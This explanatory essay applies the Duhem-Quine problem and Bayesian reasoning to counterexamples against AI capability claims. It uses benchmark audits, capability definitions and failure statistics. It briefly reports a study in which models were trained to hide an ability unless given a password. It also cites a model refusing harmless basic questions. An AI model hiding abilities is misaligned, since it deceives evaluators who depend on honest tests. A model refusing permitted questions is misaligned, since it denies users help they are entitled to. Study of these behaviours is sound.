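# How to weigh counterexamples to claims about what AI systems can do

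## Why one failure rarely settles what an AI system can do

A capability claim is a statement that a given AI system can, or cannot, do a kind of task. A counterexample is an observed failure if the claim is that the system can do the task, or an observed success if the claim is that it cannot. People often disagree about how much a single counterexample should count, and philosophers of science debated the same question in physics and astronomy long before AI systems existed.

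Suppose a developer announces that a new model can do arithmetic word problems. A user asks it how many unbroken eggs are in the crates if a farmer packs 7 crates with 24 eggs each and 15 eggs break. The model answers 168. The correct answer is 7 × 24 − 15 = 153, so the user posts the exchange as proof that the model cannot do word problems. The developer replies that the prompt was at fault because it told the model to give only a number, and that the model gets the problem right when it can write out its steps. Both agree that the model wrote 168, but they disagree about what that shows about its ability to do word problems.

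### Models, prompts, benchmarks and elicitation

The system in this example is a language model, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines as an AI model that learns from large amounts of text to do language tasks such as generating, translating or summarising. Developers usually leave some randomness in how a model picks its words, so it can answer the same question correctly on one try and incorrectly on the next.

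A prompt is the input that a user gives the model. Here it includes the egg problem and the instruction to leave out the working, and changing either can change the answer.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring method, that testers use to compare systems. GSM8K, for instance, is a widely used collection of grade-school arithmetic word problems, each with an official answer.

Elicitation is the effort to get a system's best performance. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists some of the methods: prompts that encourage the model to split a task into parts, access to tools such as a command line, several attempts from which the tester keeps the best, and software that leads the model through rounds of revision. The institute cites research in which such methods improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase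 in the computing power used for training. What a model appears able to do therefore depends a good deal on how hard somebody tried to elicit it. The glossary in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* accordingly defines capabilities as what a system can do "in specific conditions", and the developer and the user in the example are arguing about those conditions.

### The simple refutation and its missing premises

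The user reasons that if the model can do word problems, it will answer 153, and since it did not answer 153, it cannot do word problems. Logicians call this form of argument modus tollens. It is valid, so anyone who accepts both premises must accept the conclusion. Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, gives a case where he thinks it works as it stands. According to Kepler's first law, planets move in ellipses, so if astronomers plot enough positions of a planet and the points do not lie on an ellipse of the right kind, the law is false.

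The egg case goes wrong in its opening premise. "The model can do word problems" does not by itself imply that the screen will show 153. That prediction also requires auxiliary assumptions, which are things besides the claim that must hold for the result to bear on it. The problem must have only one sensible reading, and the user must have done the sum correctly. The prompt must have left the model free to use whatever skill it has. The software must have passed the text along intact and displayed the model's actual reply. And "can" must mean success on every problem this easy, without even a rare slip.

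The developer challenged the assumption about the prompt, but the assumption about the wording is also doubtful, because the problem is unclear about when the eggs broke. If the farmer dropped 15 of them before packing, the crates hold 168 unbroken eggs and the model was right.

With the missing premises restored, the argument is that the model would answer 153 if the claim and all five assumptions were true. It did not, so at least one of the six statements is false. Six statements can be true or false in 64 combinations, and the wrong answer rules out only the one in which all six are true. The claim is true in 31 of the remaining 63 combinations and false in 32. This count does not measure how probable each combination is, and many of them are implausible, but logic alone cannot rule out any more.

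### How often the test is at fault

Researchers who check benchmarks find that these assumptions do fail in practice. *KisMATH* (2025) reports that, of 1,000 problems drawn at random from GSM8K's test set, 11 had a wrong official answer and 9 had an ambiguous question. On that sample, a model that solved every sound problem would score between 98.0 and 98.9 percent against the official answers, and all its recorded failures would be due to errors in the test. The true number of bad items may be higher, because the team found them by looking at problems where OpenAI's o3 model disagreed with the official answer, and would have missed any mistake that o3 shared.

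Such mistakes also spread. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found GSM8K errors in later benchmarks whose makers had reused the old problems, sometimes in many variants. They ran 114 models on about 21,000 test items and looked for items on which stronger models matched the official answer less often than weaker ones did, a hint that the official answer is wrong. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95 percent were mislabelled, though this verdict also came from other language models. One item was about business etiquette in Japan. The official answer was that women are expected to take the lead in business meetings, so a model failed the item if it preferred the sensible response, which covered hierarchy, formal titles and punctuality.

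Benchmark errors don't explain every failure. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) revised examples from fifteen popular benchmarks to remove as many wrong labels and ambiguous questions as possible, then retested the leading models of early 2025. Those models still got some elementary word problems wrong. The bad labels had hidden these failures, because testers who attribute a percent or two of wrong answers to errors in the benchmark have little reason to examine them.

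### Duhem's thesis

The French physicist Pierre Duhem gave the classic account of this difficulty, known as Duhem's problem, in the first years of the twentieth century. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, he argued that a physicist can never test a single hypothesis, only a group of them, because the prediction comes from the disputed hypothesis together with everything else the physicist takes for granted. If the prediction fails, there is at least one error in the group, but "where this error lies is just what it does not tell us".

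One of his examples is about polarised light, which physicists of the time understood as a vibration in a particular direction. Franz Neumann had a hypothesis about the direction, and Otto Wiener worked out that if Neumann was right, two crossing beams should produce a pattern of light and dark bands. Wiener tried it, found no bands, and concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that brightness depends on the average energy of motion in the vibration. Henri Poincaré pointed out that anyone who tied brightness to the average potential energy instead could accept Wiener's result and keep Neumann's hypothesis. The experiment counted against Neumann only under a particular assumption about brightness, much as 168 counts against the model only under a particular reading of the egg problem.

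Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to infer the source of an illness from symptoms that affect the whole body, whereas a watchmaker can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel. Someone testing a language model is partly in each position. Anyone can check the official answer to a word problem by redoing the sum. It is harder to check separately whether the prompt gave the model a fair chance, because the usual evidence is more answers from the same model.

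Duhem confined his thesis to physics. He thought that experimenters in physiology are close enough to the facts to refute a hypothesis directly, for example by cutting a certain nerve root and seeing whether the limb still moves. Gillies agrees that the thesis has limits but thinks Duhem drew them in the wrong place. Observation can refute some laws of physics one at a time, such as the law of refraction for glass, and there are surely hypotheses in physiology that it cannot refute this way. For Gillies, whether the thesis applies depends on how theoretical the hypothesis is. By that standard, it applies to many capability claims, because they are about an ability and testers see only answers.

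### Quine's stronger thesis

In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, the philosopher W. V. O. Quine (1951) went much further. He wrote that statements about the world face experience "only as a corporate body", by which he meant the whole of science, including logic and mathematics. Someone willing to change enough of their other beliefs can therefore hold any statement true "come what may". A person who wants to keep believing that there are brick houses on Elm Street, after walking down it and seeing none, can decide that they were on some other street, that brick looks different from what everyone supposed, or, in the last resort, that they hallucinated the whole walk. The developer could likewise deny that 168 minus 15 is 153.

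Quine was not recommending any of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains that he thought people faced with a surprise prefer to change as few of their beliefs as possible, and to change less central beliefs before more central ones. He considered this preference practical, not required by logic.

Gillies distinguishes the two theses combined in the phrase "Duhem-Quine thesis". Duhem's thesis applies only to some hypotheses, and the group of hypotheses under test is large but limited. Quine extends the thesis to every statement and the group to all of human knowledge. Gillies finds so large a group hard to believe, since the astronomers who used Newton's laws to calculate the orbit of Uranus were not also relying on the assumption that bees make honey from nectar.

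Duhem and Quine also differ on what should stop a person from defending a hypothesis forever. Duhem's answer was "good sense", a trained judgment that goes beyond logic. Jean-Baptiste Biot defended the theory that light consists of particles for years by adding and altering assumptions, but gave it up when Léon Foucault's experiment showed that light travels more slowly in water than in air. Duhem thought that logic did not force Biot to give up the theory, but that holding out longer would have been unreasonable. Quine has no similar notion and makes only brief remarks about pragmatism. It is not clear that Duhem's answer is much better. Gillies thinks good sense needs further analysis, and points out that Duhem himself rejected atoms, Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism and Einstein's relativity.

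Duhem's version is more useful for an argument about a wrong answer to a word problem, because only a few assumptions are open to serious question and the parties can write them down. Quine's version is a reminder that a determined defender can always add another assumption to the list.

### Two opposite errors

Someone who ignores Duhem's problem treats every failure as decisive. Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, called a position of this kind "naive falsificationism" and said it confuses finding that a theory conflicts with a result with rejecting the theory. He imagined astronomers who test a theory of gravity with a radio telescope and get readings that contradict it. They could give up either the theory of gravity or the theory of how radio telescopes work, and the readings fit either choice. The *KisMATH* team made the less usual choice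 when it took o3's disagreement with an official answer as a reason to suspect the answer.

Someone can exploit Duhem's problem to dismiss every failure. In *How to never be wrong*, Gershman (2018) asks how anyone can tell good theories from bad ones if changing an assumption can rescue any theory. A developer might blame the prompt for one failure, the wording for the next, and a random slip for a third. Each excuse may be true. But if there will always be an excuse, the claim that the model can do word problems rules nothing out, and it doesn't help a user decide whether to rely on the model.

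Nineteenth-century astronomers faced both dangers, in two cases that looked alike at first. Uranus was straying from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. If astronomers had treated this as decisive, they would have dropped the theory in the 1840s. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier instead blamed the assumption that there were only seven planets and calculated where an eighth would have to be. In 1846 observers found Neptune less than a degree from the predicted spot. Mercury was also off course, by about 41 seconds of arc per century, and Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, close to the sun. Nobody could confirm that Vulcan existed, though Le Verrier believed in it until he died. This time Newton's theory was wrong, and Einstein's general relativity explained the discrepancy in 1915.

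Lakatos judged a series of such rescues by whether it predicts new facts that observation then confirms. Gershman uses probabilities to divide the blame.

### Claims that a system cannot do something

The same reasoning applies in reverse when the claim is that a model cannot do word problems and the counterexample is a correct answer. The simple argument is that a model that cannot do them will fail, and this one succeeded, so it can do them. This argument also needs auxiliary assumptions. The answer must not have been a lucky guess, and a random guess on a question with four options is right one time in four. The user must not have given away the solution in the prompt. There must also be no contamination, which occurs when test questions or their answers are in the model's training data.

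Land and Bikel found a case of success that probably did not reflect skill. Reward models score the answers of other models. On the items whose official answers the audit had flagged as wrong, a reward model called Skywork-Reward V2 agreed with the official answer 78 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for its peers. Better judgment should lower agreement with wrong answers. Contamination or tuning the model specifically for that benchmark could raise it, but the responses alone are not enough to tell which happened.

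A believer in AI can treat a single correct answer as decisive, and a sceptic can dismiss every correct answer as memorised. Sceptics also tend to support a "cannot" claim by collecting failures, but the model may have an ability that testers have not yet elicited. *The Elicitation Game* notes that testers have sometimes drawn abilities out of a model long after its release. For that study, researchers trained language models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. A tester who lacks the password and tries nothing else could record any number of failures, and the claim that the model cannot do the task would still be false.

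## What a capability claim says, and which results contradict it

The user and the developer in the egg example never settled what "can do word problems" meant. If the claim means that the model has solved at least one, the answer of 168 is irrelevant. If it means that the model never gets one wrong, 168 refutes it, provided that the question and the prompt were fair. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue similarly in *Position* that anyone who treats a benchmark score as evidence of capability has already assumed some theory of what it means to be capable at the task.

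### Six forms of the claim

People use "can" and "cannot" to make at least six different claims. The table lists these claims for word problems. Its entries apply when the auxiliary assumptions hold, so that a recorded failure is a real failure.

| Form | Example | Result that contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Has done it once | It solved this problem on Tuesday | Evidence that Tuesday's success was not genuine; failures on other days are irrelevant |
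| Can do it with enough attempts or help | It solves any such problem within 20 tries | Twenty failures on one such problem, with the promised help available |
| Usually does it | It solves most such problems first time | A success rate clearly below half on a fair sample |
| Does it reliably | It solves 95% first time | More failures in a fair sample than a 95% rate would plausibly produce |
| Does it as well as a named group of people | It does as well as twelve-year-olds | A clearly lower score than twelve-year-olds get on the same problems under the same conditions |
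| Cannot do it | No prompt or tool will get it to solve one | One genuine success |

"With enough attempts" is the hardest of these to contradict, because unless the speaker gives a number, no run of failures is long enough. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) shows how weak the claim can be even with numbers. It defines "accuracy" as a model's average chance of answering correctly in one attempt, and "capability" as its average chance of getting at least one right answer in a set number of attempts. It counts a question as within the model's range if the model's chance on a single attempt is above a small threshold, typically between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. If the threshold is 1 in 1,000, a tester would need to see about 3,000 failures in a row before the probability of that happening by bad luck fell below 5 percent.

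Help makes a similar difference. *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026) describes programming tests in which a model keeps most of the credit if it fails a requirement and then repairs it. Two generations of models had average scores less than a point apart, but on tasks using Docker, a tool for packaging software, the share that worked first time rose from 19 percent with the older generation to 75 percent with the newer one. Both could do the work eventually, but somebody using the older one had far more to correct.

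### Strong claims and weak defences

A speaker can assert a strong form of a claim and then defend a weak one. Suppose the developer tells customers that the model can do word problems. The customers plan to rely on it, so they take the claim to mean "does it reliably". When the user posts the egg problem, the developer points to hundreds of problems that the model solved in testing. Those results support "has done it", which nobody had disputed, but they don't show how often customers will get a wrong answer.

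Sceptics also change their claims after seeing counterexamples. Someone says that language models cannot do arithmetic, sees several correct sums, and replies that they meant "cannot do it reliably". The new claim may well be true, but it is different from the original, and a few correct sums do not contradict it.

Often nobody is being dishonest, because the word "can" covers all of these claims. If a model solves 10 percent of the problems it meets, someone who allows it a few tries may say it can solve them, while someone who needs the right answer the first time may say it can't. They may agree about every result and still disagree about what the model can do. Retreating to the weaker claim is harmless if the speaker openly gives up the stronger one, but misleading if the stronger claim later reappears in advertisements.

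### Harding and Sharadin's account

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, try to explain what we ordinarily mean when we say a model can do something. They begin with an imaginary program, UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks each piece of output at random. It has some chance of producing any given correct answer, but hardly anyone would say it has the ability to answer questions. So a capability requires more or less reliable success over a range of questions. A capable model can still fail because of a bad prompt (the difference between competence and performance), so its success need only be reliable under some suitable set of conditions.

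Harding and Sharadin think most practitioners stop there, and that this is a mistake because even reliable success can be a coincidence. Their example is Kevin, who sorts Ming vases from forgeries without error. He may have memorised these particular vases, or he may be sorting them by condition when the forgeries happen to be the battered ones. Similarly, if a user tells a model to answer 57 to every question and then asks for 23 + 34, the model gives the right sum without adding.

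*On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* recounts a real case of this from early twentieth-century Germany. A horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst found that Hans failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer or Hans could not see the questioner's face. Hans was stopping when he saw small changes in the questioner's expression.

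To exclude such cases, Harding and Sharadin say that a model can do a task if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds when it "tries". A model counts as trying to add, whether or not it has a will, if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at adding. In the test they propose, the output should change when the tester changes something that matters to the task, such as replacing 23 with 24, but not when the tester changes something that doesn't matter, such as writing "the sum of" in place of a plus sign. The model that was told to output 57 fails because it would still output 57 after the change to 24.

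A tester who follows this account asks the model many questions under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that were not attempts to answer, and looks for a set of conditions under which the rest are reliably correct. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes up this definition. Under it, a refusal is not a failed attempt. Harding and Sharadin think that training a model to be harmless mostly reduces how often it tries to do things such as write hate speech, and leaves its ability to do them intact.

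The account belongs to an old family of theories on which a person can do something if they would do it when they tried, and it shares a well-known problem with them. If the training worked so well that no prompt could ever get the model to try, the model would seem to have lost the ability, yet it may still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin admit the difficulty and suggest asking instead whether anything the model is at all likely to attempt would result in the task getting done. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, find that some of the older theories' problems also affect their successors, which treat an ability as a disposition to succeed when trying.

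Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, proposes instead that having an ability means succeeding in a sufficient proportion of possible situations. On this view, ability comes in degrees, and much of the vagueness in "can" is about what proportion is sufficient and which situations count, which are the questions people actually disagree on. Harding and Sharadin also leave the proportion open. They say that the threshold for "reliably" depends on the capability, and that for a harmful capability a single instance may be enough to cause concern.

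They acknowledge that their test for trying has limits. In translation, any change to the text may change the task, so the tester may have no irrelevant change to make. A test of behaviour also cannot distinguish between two abilities that would produce the same behaviour in every situation.

The egg problem suggests a further difficulty, which is that whether a model was trying to solve a problem can depend on which change the tester looks at. Suppose the model still answers 168 when the user changes the number of broken eggs from 15 to 16, but answers 192 when the user changes the number of crates from 7 to 8. If the tester goes by the broken eggs, the model was not trying, and its failure doesn't count. A model that always overlooked the breakages could then never fail a problem of this kind. Harding and Sharadin suggest that the tester fix the test for trying in advance, and be wary of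 crediting a model with an ability if it tries on only a narrow range of questions. Even so, overlooking part of a question is often the failure the critic is complaining about.

### What a few trials can show

Once a claim includes a success rate, anyone can calculate how surprising a given number of failures would be. Suppose a developer claims 95 percent and a user gives the model ten fresh problems. If the claim is true and the results are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. That leaves a 40 percent chance of at least one failure, so a user who finds one has learned very little. The chance is about 32 percent for exactly one failure, 7 percent for exactly two, and 1 percent for three or more, so three failures in ten would be a serious counterexample.

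Short runs of success are just as weak as evidence. A model that solves only 80 percent of such problems will still get ten out of ten about one time in nine. The user would need 59 successes in a row to make a rate of 95 percent or lower implausible, meaning that a model with such a rate would match the record less than 5 percent of the time.

A system that succeeds at a task 10 percent of the time has about an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries (1 − 0.9^20). Twenty tries will therefore probably refute the claim that it cannot do the task at all, but a report that includes only the successes would leave out about 18 failures on average.

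These figures assume that each trial uses a new task. A model asked the same question ten times may fail every time because of something in the wording, so ten such failures are not equivalent to failing ten different questions.

### Failures picked out for publication

The calculations also assume that the user reports whatever happens. But most famous failures become public because thousands of people try things and somebody posts the most embarrassing result. If a model gets 99.9 percent of its tasks right and people give it 10,000 of them, they should expect about ten failures, and the chance of none is less than 1 in 20,000. If it gets only half right, they should expect 5,000 failures. Either way, someone will almost certainly have a failure to post, so the post is almost no evidence of which kind of model it is.

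The post does refute the claim that the model never fails. Publicised successes are weak evidence for the same reason, since a model that succeeds once in a hundred tries would give its admirers about 100 successes to choose from. Harding and Sharadin therefore treat cherry-picked examples as weaker evidence of what a model can do.

A publicised failure can suggest what to test. Evaluators can write new questions of the same kind, decide in advance how many to ask, and count every answer. If the model fails a large share of the questions, its reliability on that kind of task is in doubt.

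### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *Humanity's First Exam*. The Google team collected widely shared posts about elementary mistakes by leading models, identified the skills involved, and wrote new questions for each skill. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The team kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They then wrote variants with different names, wording or layout, and grouped each question with its variants as a family. They removed a family if more than one of four people got its original question wrong, and checked the rest for ambiguity and bad answers. This left 544 questions in 136 families of four. Eighteen models answered every question six times, without tools.

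The team distinguishes a model's ceiling, what it gets right at least once in several tries, from its floor, what it gets right every time. For a single question, the ceiling is the chance that at least one of four answers drawn at random from the six is right, and the floor is the chance that all four are. A model that was right three times out of six has a ceiling of 100 percent and a floor of zero. If it was right five times, the ceiling is still 100 percent and the floor is one third, because only 5 of the 15 possible draws leave out the wrong answer. For a family, the ceiling requires at least one right answer in 16, and the floor requires all 16 to be right.

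The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try, but their floors for whole families averaged 86 percent. The gap was much wider for weaker models.

| Model | Right on a single try | At least one of 16 right | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
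| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The three columns come from the same answers, so a company could truthfully advertise the last model in the table as able to solve nearly all these kinds of problem. Kelly and colleagues conclude from the high ceilings that leading models rarely fail elementary tasks for lack of underlying capability. One right answer in 16 is weak evidence for that, because on questions with four options, random guessing would produce at least one 99 percent of the time. The team also found that, on average, about half of the shortfall in the floor came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, where the more natural conclusion is that the model could not do them.

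The models' mistakes were far from independent. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had fallen at random, its single-try rate of 97.8 percent would have produced 16 right answers in a row about 70 percent of the time. The team measured 92.4 percent, because the errors were concentrated on a few questions. Different models also tended to fail the same questions. In one family of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 wrong answers out of 108, while the other three questions produced 11 wrong answers in total.

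The results do not show how often models fail on everyday requests, because the team chose questions that had already caused a failure. The filter was not very strict, though. If each of the five models answered a question correctly 95 percent of the time, the chance of at least one error in their 20 total tries would still be about 64 percent. Also, 16 of the 18 models in the final test came out after the team had finished collecting questions, so most of the recorded failures came from models that were not used to select the questions.

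The results also don't show that people are more reliable. Even after the team removed the questions that people found hard, human raters working with pen and paper got 90.8 percent of the original questions right. The best models did better on a single try. Nobody gave the human raters the variants or asked them the same question repeatedly, so there is no human floor to compare with the models'.

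The scoring also departs from Harding and Sharadin's account, under which a tester would set refusals aside. Kelly and colleagues count them as failures because they think a model should not refuse harmless, basic questions. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6 percent of its tries, which lowered its floor by 4.4 points. Someone who wants to know whether the model has the skill should leave refusals out, while someone who needs an answer should count them.

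### Uneven ability and summary claims

On the full set of candidate questions, the human raters did best on questions about images and worst on those about mathematics, symbols and logic. The models showed the opposite pattern, averaging 98 percent on mathematical and symbolic questions and 83 percent on those about images.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that we should expect this kind of unevenness. They call an intelligence "strange" if its pattern of strengths and weaknesses is unfamiliar to us. It may far exceed people at one task and then make a mistake at the next that few people would make. They take intelligence to be the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. Because there are many goals and environments and no correct way to weight them, any single score for overall intelligence is arbitrary,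 and an equally sensible weighting could produce a very different score.

They therefore argue that neither a bizarre failure on one task nor a high score on one test, such as an IQ test, shows whether a system has broad ability. They compare the bizarre failures to optical illusions. Researchers can make an image classifier mislabel a picture by altering it in ways people can't see, but people also make ridiculous mistakes about certain drawings, and nobody concludes from this that humans are unintelligent.

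*Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) draws a harsher conclusion, taking failures of this kind as strong evidence that language models lack robust competence in many tasks. In one study it cites, GPT-4 scored nearly 100 percent on some versions of a puzzle about what a person with a false belief would think, and zero on two slightly different versions. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the result cannot support a claim about current models. But it did count against the claim that GPT-4 could solve that kind of puzzle. The comparison with optical illusions does not change this, because someone who claims to judge the lengths of lines accurately by eye is still wrong about the lines in the illusion. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument defends claims about broad intelligence against odd failures, but not claims about the task on which the failures occurred.

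Their objection to single scores is also weaker when somebody has a particular use in mind. A company that wants a model to process invoices can weight each kind of invoice by how often it arrives, and the resulting average isn't arbitrary. But the average can still leave out what the company most needs to know, which is which tasks the model does reliably. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives an example with ten tasks and a success rate of 60 percent. One model might do six tasks every time and the other four never. Another might do nine tasks on some attempts but none every time. The company could give the first model its six tasks and do the rest by hand, but it would have to check everything the second model produced.

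An overall score can also differ widely from a model's scores on individual skills. Claude Fable 5.1's floor in Humanity's First Exam was 49.7 percent overall, but 81.5 percent on reasoning and language and 30.5 percent on vision.

Researchers can instead replace the single figure with a profile. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes an approach in which they rate how much each task demands on several dimensions, estimate a model's level on each, and predict success from the two together. A failure then counts heavily against the estimate if the task is well below the model's estimated level, but counts for little if the task is very demanding. The ratings must reflect what is difficult for the model, and difficulty for humans may be a poor substitute. In Humanity's First Exam, models averaged 89 percent on the questions that all four human raters solved and 93 percent on those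 that one of the four got wrong.

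## How to divide the blame between the claim and the test

Once the parties agree on what a capability claim means, they can ask how much a particular failure should lower their confidence in it. This depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the failure if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The failure is evidence against the claim if the ratio is below 1 and evidence for it if the ratio is above 1. By Bayes' theorem, someone who learns of the failure should multiply their odds on the claim by this ratio. Odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4.

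Suppose a model solves either 95 percent of word problems, as its developer claims, or only 80 percent. A user who gives the developer's claim a probability of 0.8 tries ten problems. Exactly three failures would occur about 1 percent of the time at the higher rate and 20 percent of the time at the lower one. That result is about 19 times as likely at the lower rate, so it should reduce the user's confidence in the claim from 0.8 to 0.17. Exactly one failure would occur 32 percent of the time at the higher rate and 27 percent at the lower. That result is about 1.2 times as likely at the higher rate, so it should raise the user's confidence slightly, to 0.82.

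This calculation assumes that the questions are fair and the official answers are correct. If the user doubts that, some of the blame for a failure belongs to the test.

### Strevens's formula

The philosopher Michael Strevens proposed a formula for this case in 2001, which Gershman uses to explain why people's beliefs survive contrary evidence. Let h be the capability claim, a the auxiliary assumption that the test is fair, and d the failure. P(a|h) is the probability that the test is fair if the claim is true. If h and a were both true, the model would have succeeded, so d rules out that combination. Strevens assumes that d tells us nothing else relevant to h. The new probability of h is then its probability given that h and a are not both true:

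P(h|d) = P(h and not a) / P(not both h and a)

The top line is P(h) × (1 − P(a|h)), and the bottom line is 1 minus the probability that both are true, so

P(h|d) = P(h) × (1 − P(a|h)) / (1 − P(a|h)P(h))

The probability that h is false becomes (1 − P(h)) / (1 − P(a|h)P(h)). Dividing the new probability that h is true by this one cancels the shared denominator and shows that the failure multiplies the odds on h by 1 − P(a|h), the probability that the test is unfair if the claim is true. The more someone trusted the test beforehand, the more a failure should lower their odds on the claim.

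Counting cases gives the same answer. If the claim is true in 80 of 100 cases and the test is fair nine times out of ten, the failure rules out the 72 cases in which the claim is true and the test is fair. That leaves 8 cases in which the claim is true and 20 in which it is false, so the probability that the claim is true is 8/28, or about 0.29. If the test is fair only half the time, the failure rules out 40 cases, and the probability is 40/60, or about 0.67.

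The test loses credit too. If its fairness does not depend on whether the claim is true, the figures are as follows.

| Trust in the test before | Confidence in the claim before | Confidence in the claim after | Trust in the test after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.17 |

In the bottom row, someone who blames the test is probably right, and the claim has still lost ground.

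The formula also applies to claims that a model cannot do something. A sceptic who is 80 percent sure that a model cannot do a task, and 90 percent sure that it could not have guessed or already known the answer, should be only 29 percent sure of the first claim after one success.

### A series of excuses

Suppose the model now fails three tests, each of which the developer trusted at 0.5, and the possible faults in the tests are unrelated. Each failure halves the odds on the claim, from 4 to 2, then 1, then 0.5, so the developer's confidence should fall from 0.80 to 0.67, then 0.50, then 0.33.

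After the third failure, the probability that any particular test was unfair is 0.67, so the developer's excuse for each failure, considered by itself, is twice as likely to be true as false. Yet the claim now has only a one-in-three chance of being true. It can be true only if all three excuses are true, and before the tests the chance of that was one in eight. A critic can therefore show that the defence has become implausible without refuting any one of the excuses.

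The result changes if the excuses have a common cause. Perhaps all three tests used the same instruction to leave out the working, and this instruction either ruins every answer or does no harm. The second and third failures add no evidence, because if the claim is true and the first test was unfair, the other two were unfair too. Confidence stays at 0.67 however many times the user repeats the test. In an intermediate case, where the claim being true and each unfair test raise the probability that the next test is unfair to 0.8, the three failures bring confidence down to 0.56.

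A developer who blames all three failures on one shared cause therefore concedes less than one who gives a separate excuse for each. The single excuse is also easier to check, since anyone can remove the instruction and rerun all three tests.

### Objections to the idealisation

Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that Strevens's simplifying assumption is much stronger than it looks. In the full calculation, the correct factor is (1 − P(a|h)) multiplied by a ratio, the probability of failure if the claim is true but the test unfair divided by the probability of failure if the claim is false. Strevens's formula sets this ratio to 1.

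An unclear prompt might make a capable model fail only half the time, while an incapable model would fail regardless. The second ratio is then 0.5, and a failure on a test trusted at 0.5 should lower confidence in the claim from 0.8 to 0.5. The formula gives 0.67, which is too high in this case.

A test with a wrong answer key can be too harsh. A capable model will disagree with the key, whereas a weak one may make the same mistake as the person who wrote it, so failing such a question can even be a good sign. Land and Bikel used this pattern to find mislabelled questions.

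Strevens replied that he had set out to isolate the part of a failure's effect that comes from refuting the conjunction of claim and auxiliary. Gershman notes that the formula does not hold if the result bears on the claim in some other way, and thinks such cases are probably rare. In AI testing they seem fairly common, because many unfair tests make failure more likely without guaranteeing it. The formula is still a convenient first estimate, and anyone who knows how the test might have gone wrong can put in the second ratio. *The Quine-Duhem Thesis* compares Strevens's model with an older one by Jon Dorling and favors Dorling's.

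### Where the starting probabilities come from

The formula also depends on how confident someone was to begin with. Gershman argues that a person with a strong prior belief can rationally resist contrary evidence. A developer who is 99 percent sure of a claim and trusts the test at 50 percent should still be 98 percent sure of the claim after a failure. This may look like stubbornness to an onlooker who began at 50 percent and is now at 33 percent.

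A strong prior delays the effect of repeated failures but does not cancel it. Each independent failure halves the developer's odds just as it halves the onlooker's, and after seven failures the developer should think the claim more likely false than true. The developer can avoid this only by trusting the tests less. Gershman describes campaigns that attack the whole measuring device in this way, such as the tobacco industry's efforts to undermine faith in studies of smoking. If someone says that all benchmarks are worthless, and so trusts each one at 0.05, a failure lowers their confidence in the claim only from 0.80 to 0.79. They should then also stop citing good benchmark scores, since a pass on a worthless test is no better evidence than a failure.

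Different views of the test can even make people disagree more. In an experiment that Gershman discusses, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two invented studies, which had opposite results on whether it deters crime. Both groups became more convinced of their original views. Later researchers showed that this could be rational if the readers suspected bias in research, because a study that contradicted their view would then strengthen that suspicion.

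In *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, Mayo (1997) gives this freedom as a reason to reject the whole approach. She criticizes Dorling's analysis of a nineteenth-century case in which the moon's motion did not match a prediction from Newton's theory. The prediction assumed that tidal friction was too small to matter. Dorling gave Newton's theory a starting probability of 0.9 and the assumption about tidal friction 0.6. He also supposed that the observed motion was 50 times more probable if the assumption was false than if it was true and Newton's theory was wrong. With these numbers, the probability of the theory falls only from 0.9 to 0.897, while that of the assumption falls from 0.6 to 0.003.

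Mayo objects that the same method can produce the opposite verdict. Someone who swaps the theory and the assumption in all of these numbers, including the 50-to-1 ratio, will blame Newton's theory and keep the assumption about the tides. Both calculations obey Bayes' theorem. She compares the exercise to homework in which the student knows the verdict and has to find probabilities that produce it. In her view, scientists settle what went wrong by refusing to accept an excuse until somebody has found separate evidence for it, not by describing their degrees of belief.

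### Testing the excuse separately

Mayo would have researchers test the auxiliary assumption by itself, with a test it would very probably fail if it were false. She accepts Duhem's comparison of the physicist to a doctor but points out that a doctor can test for strep throat without listing every other illness that causes a fever or estimating how likely each is.

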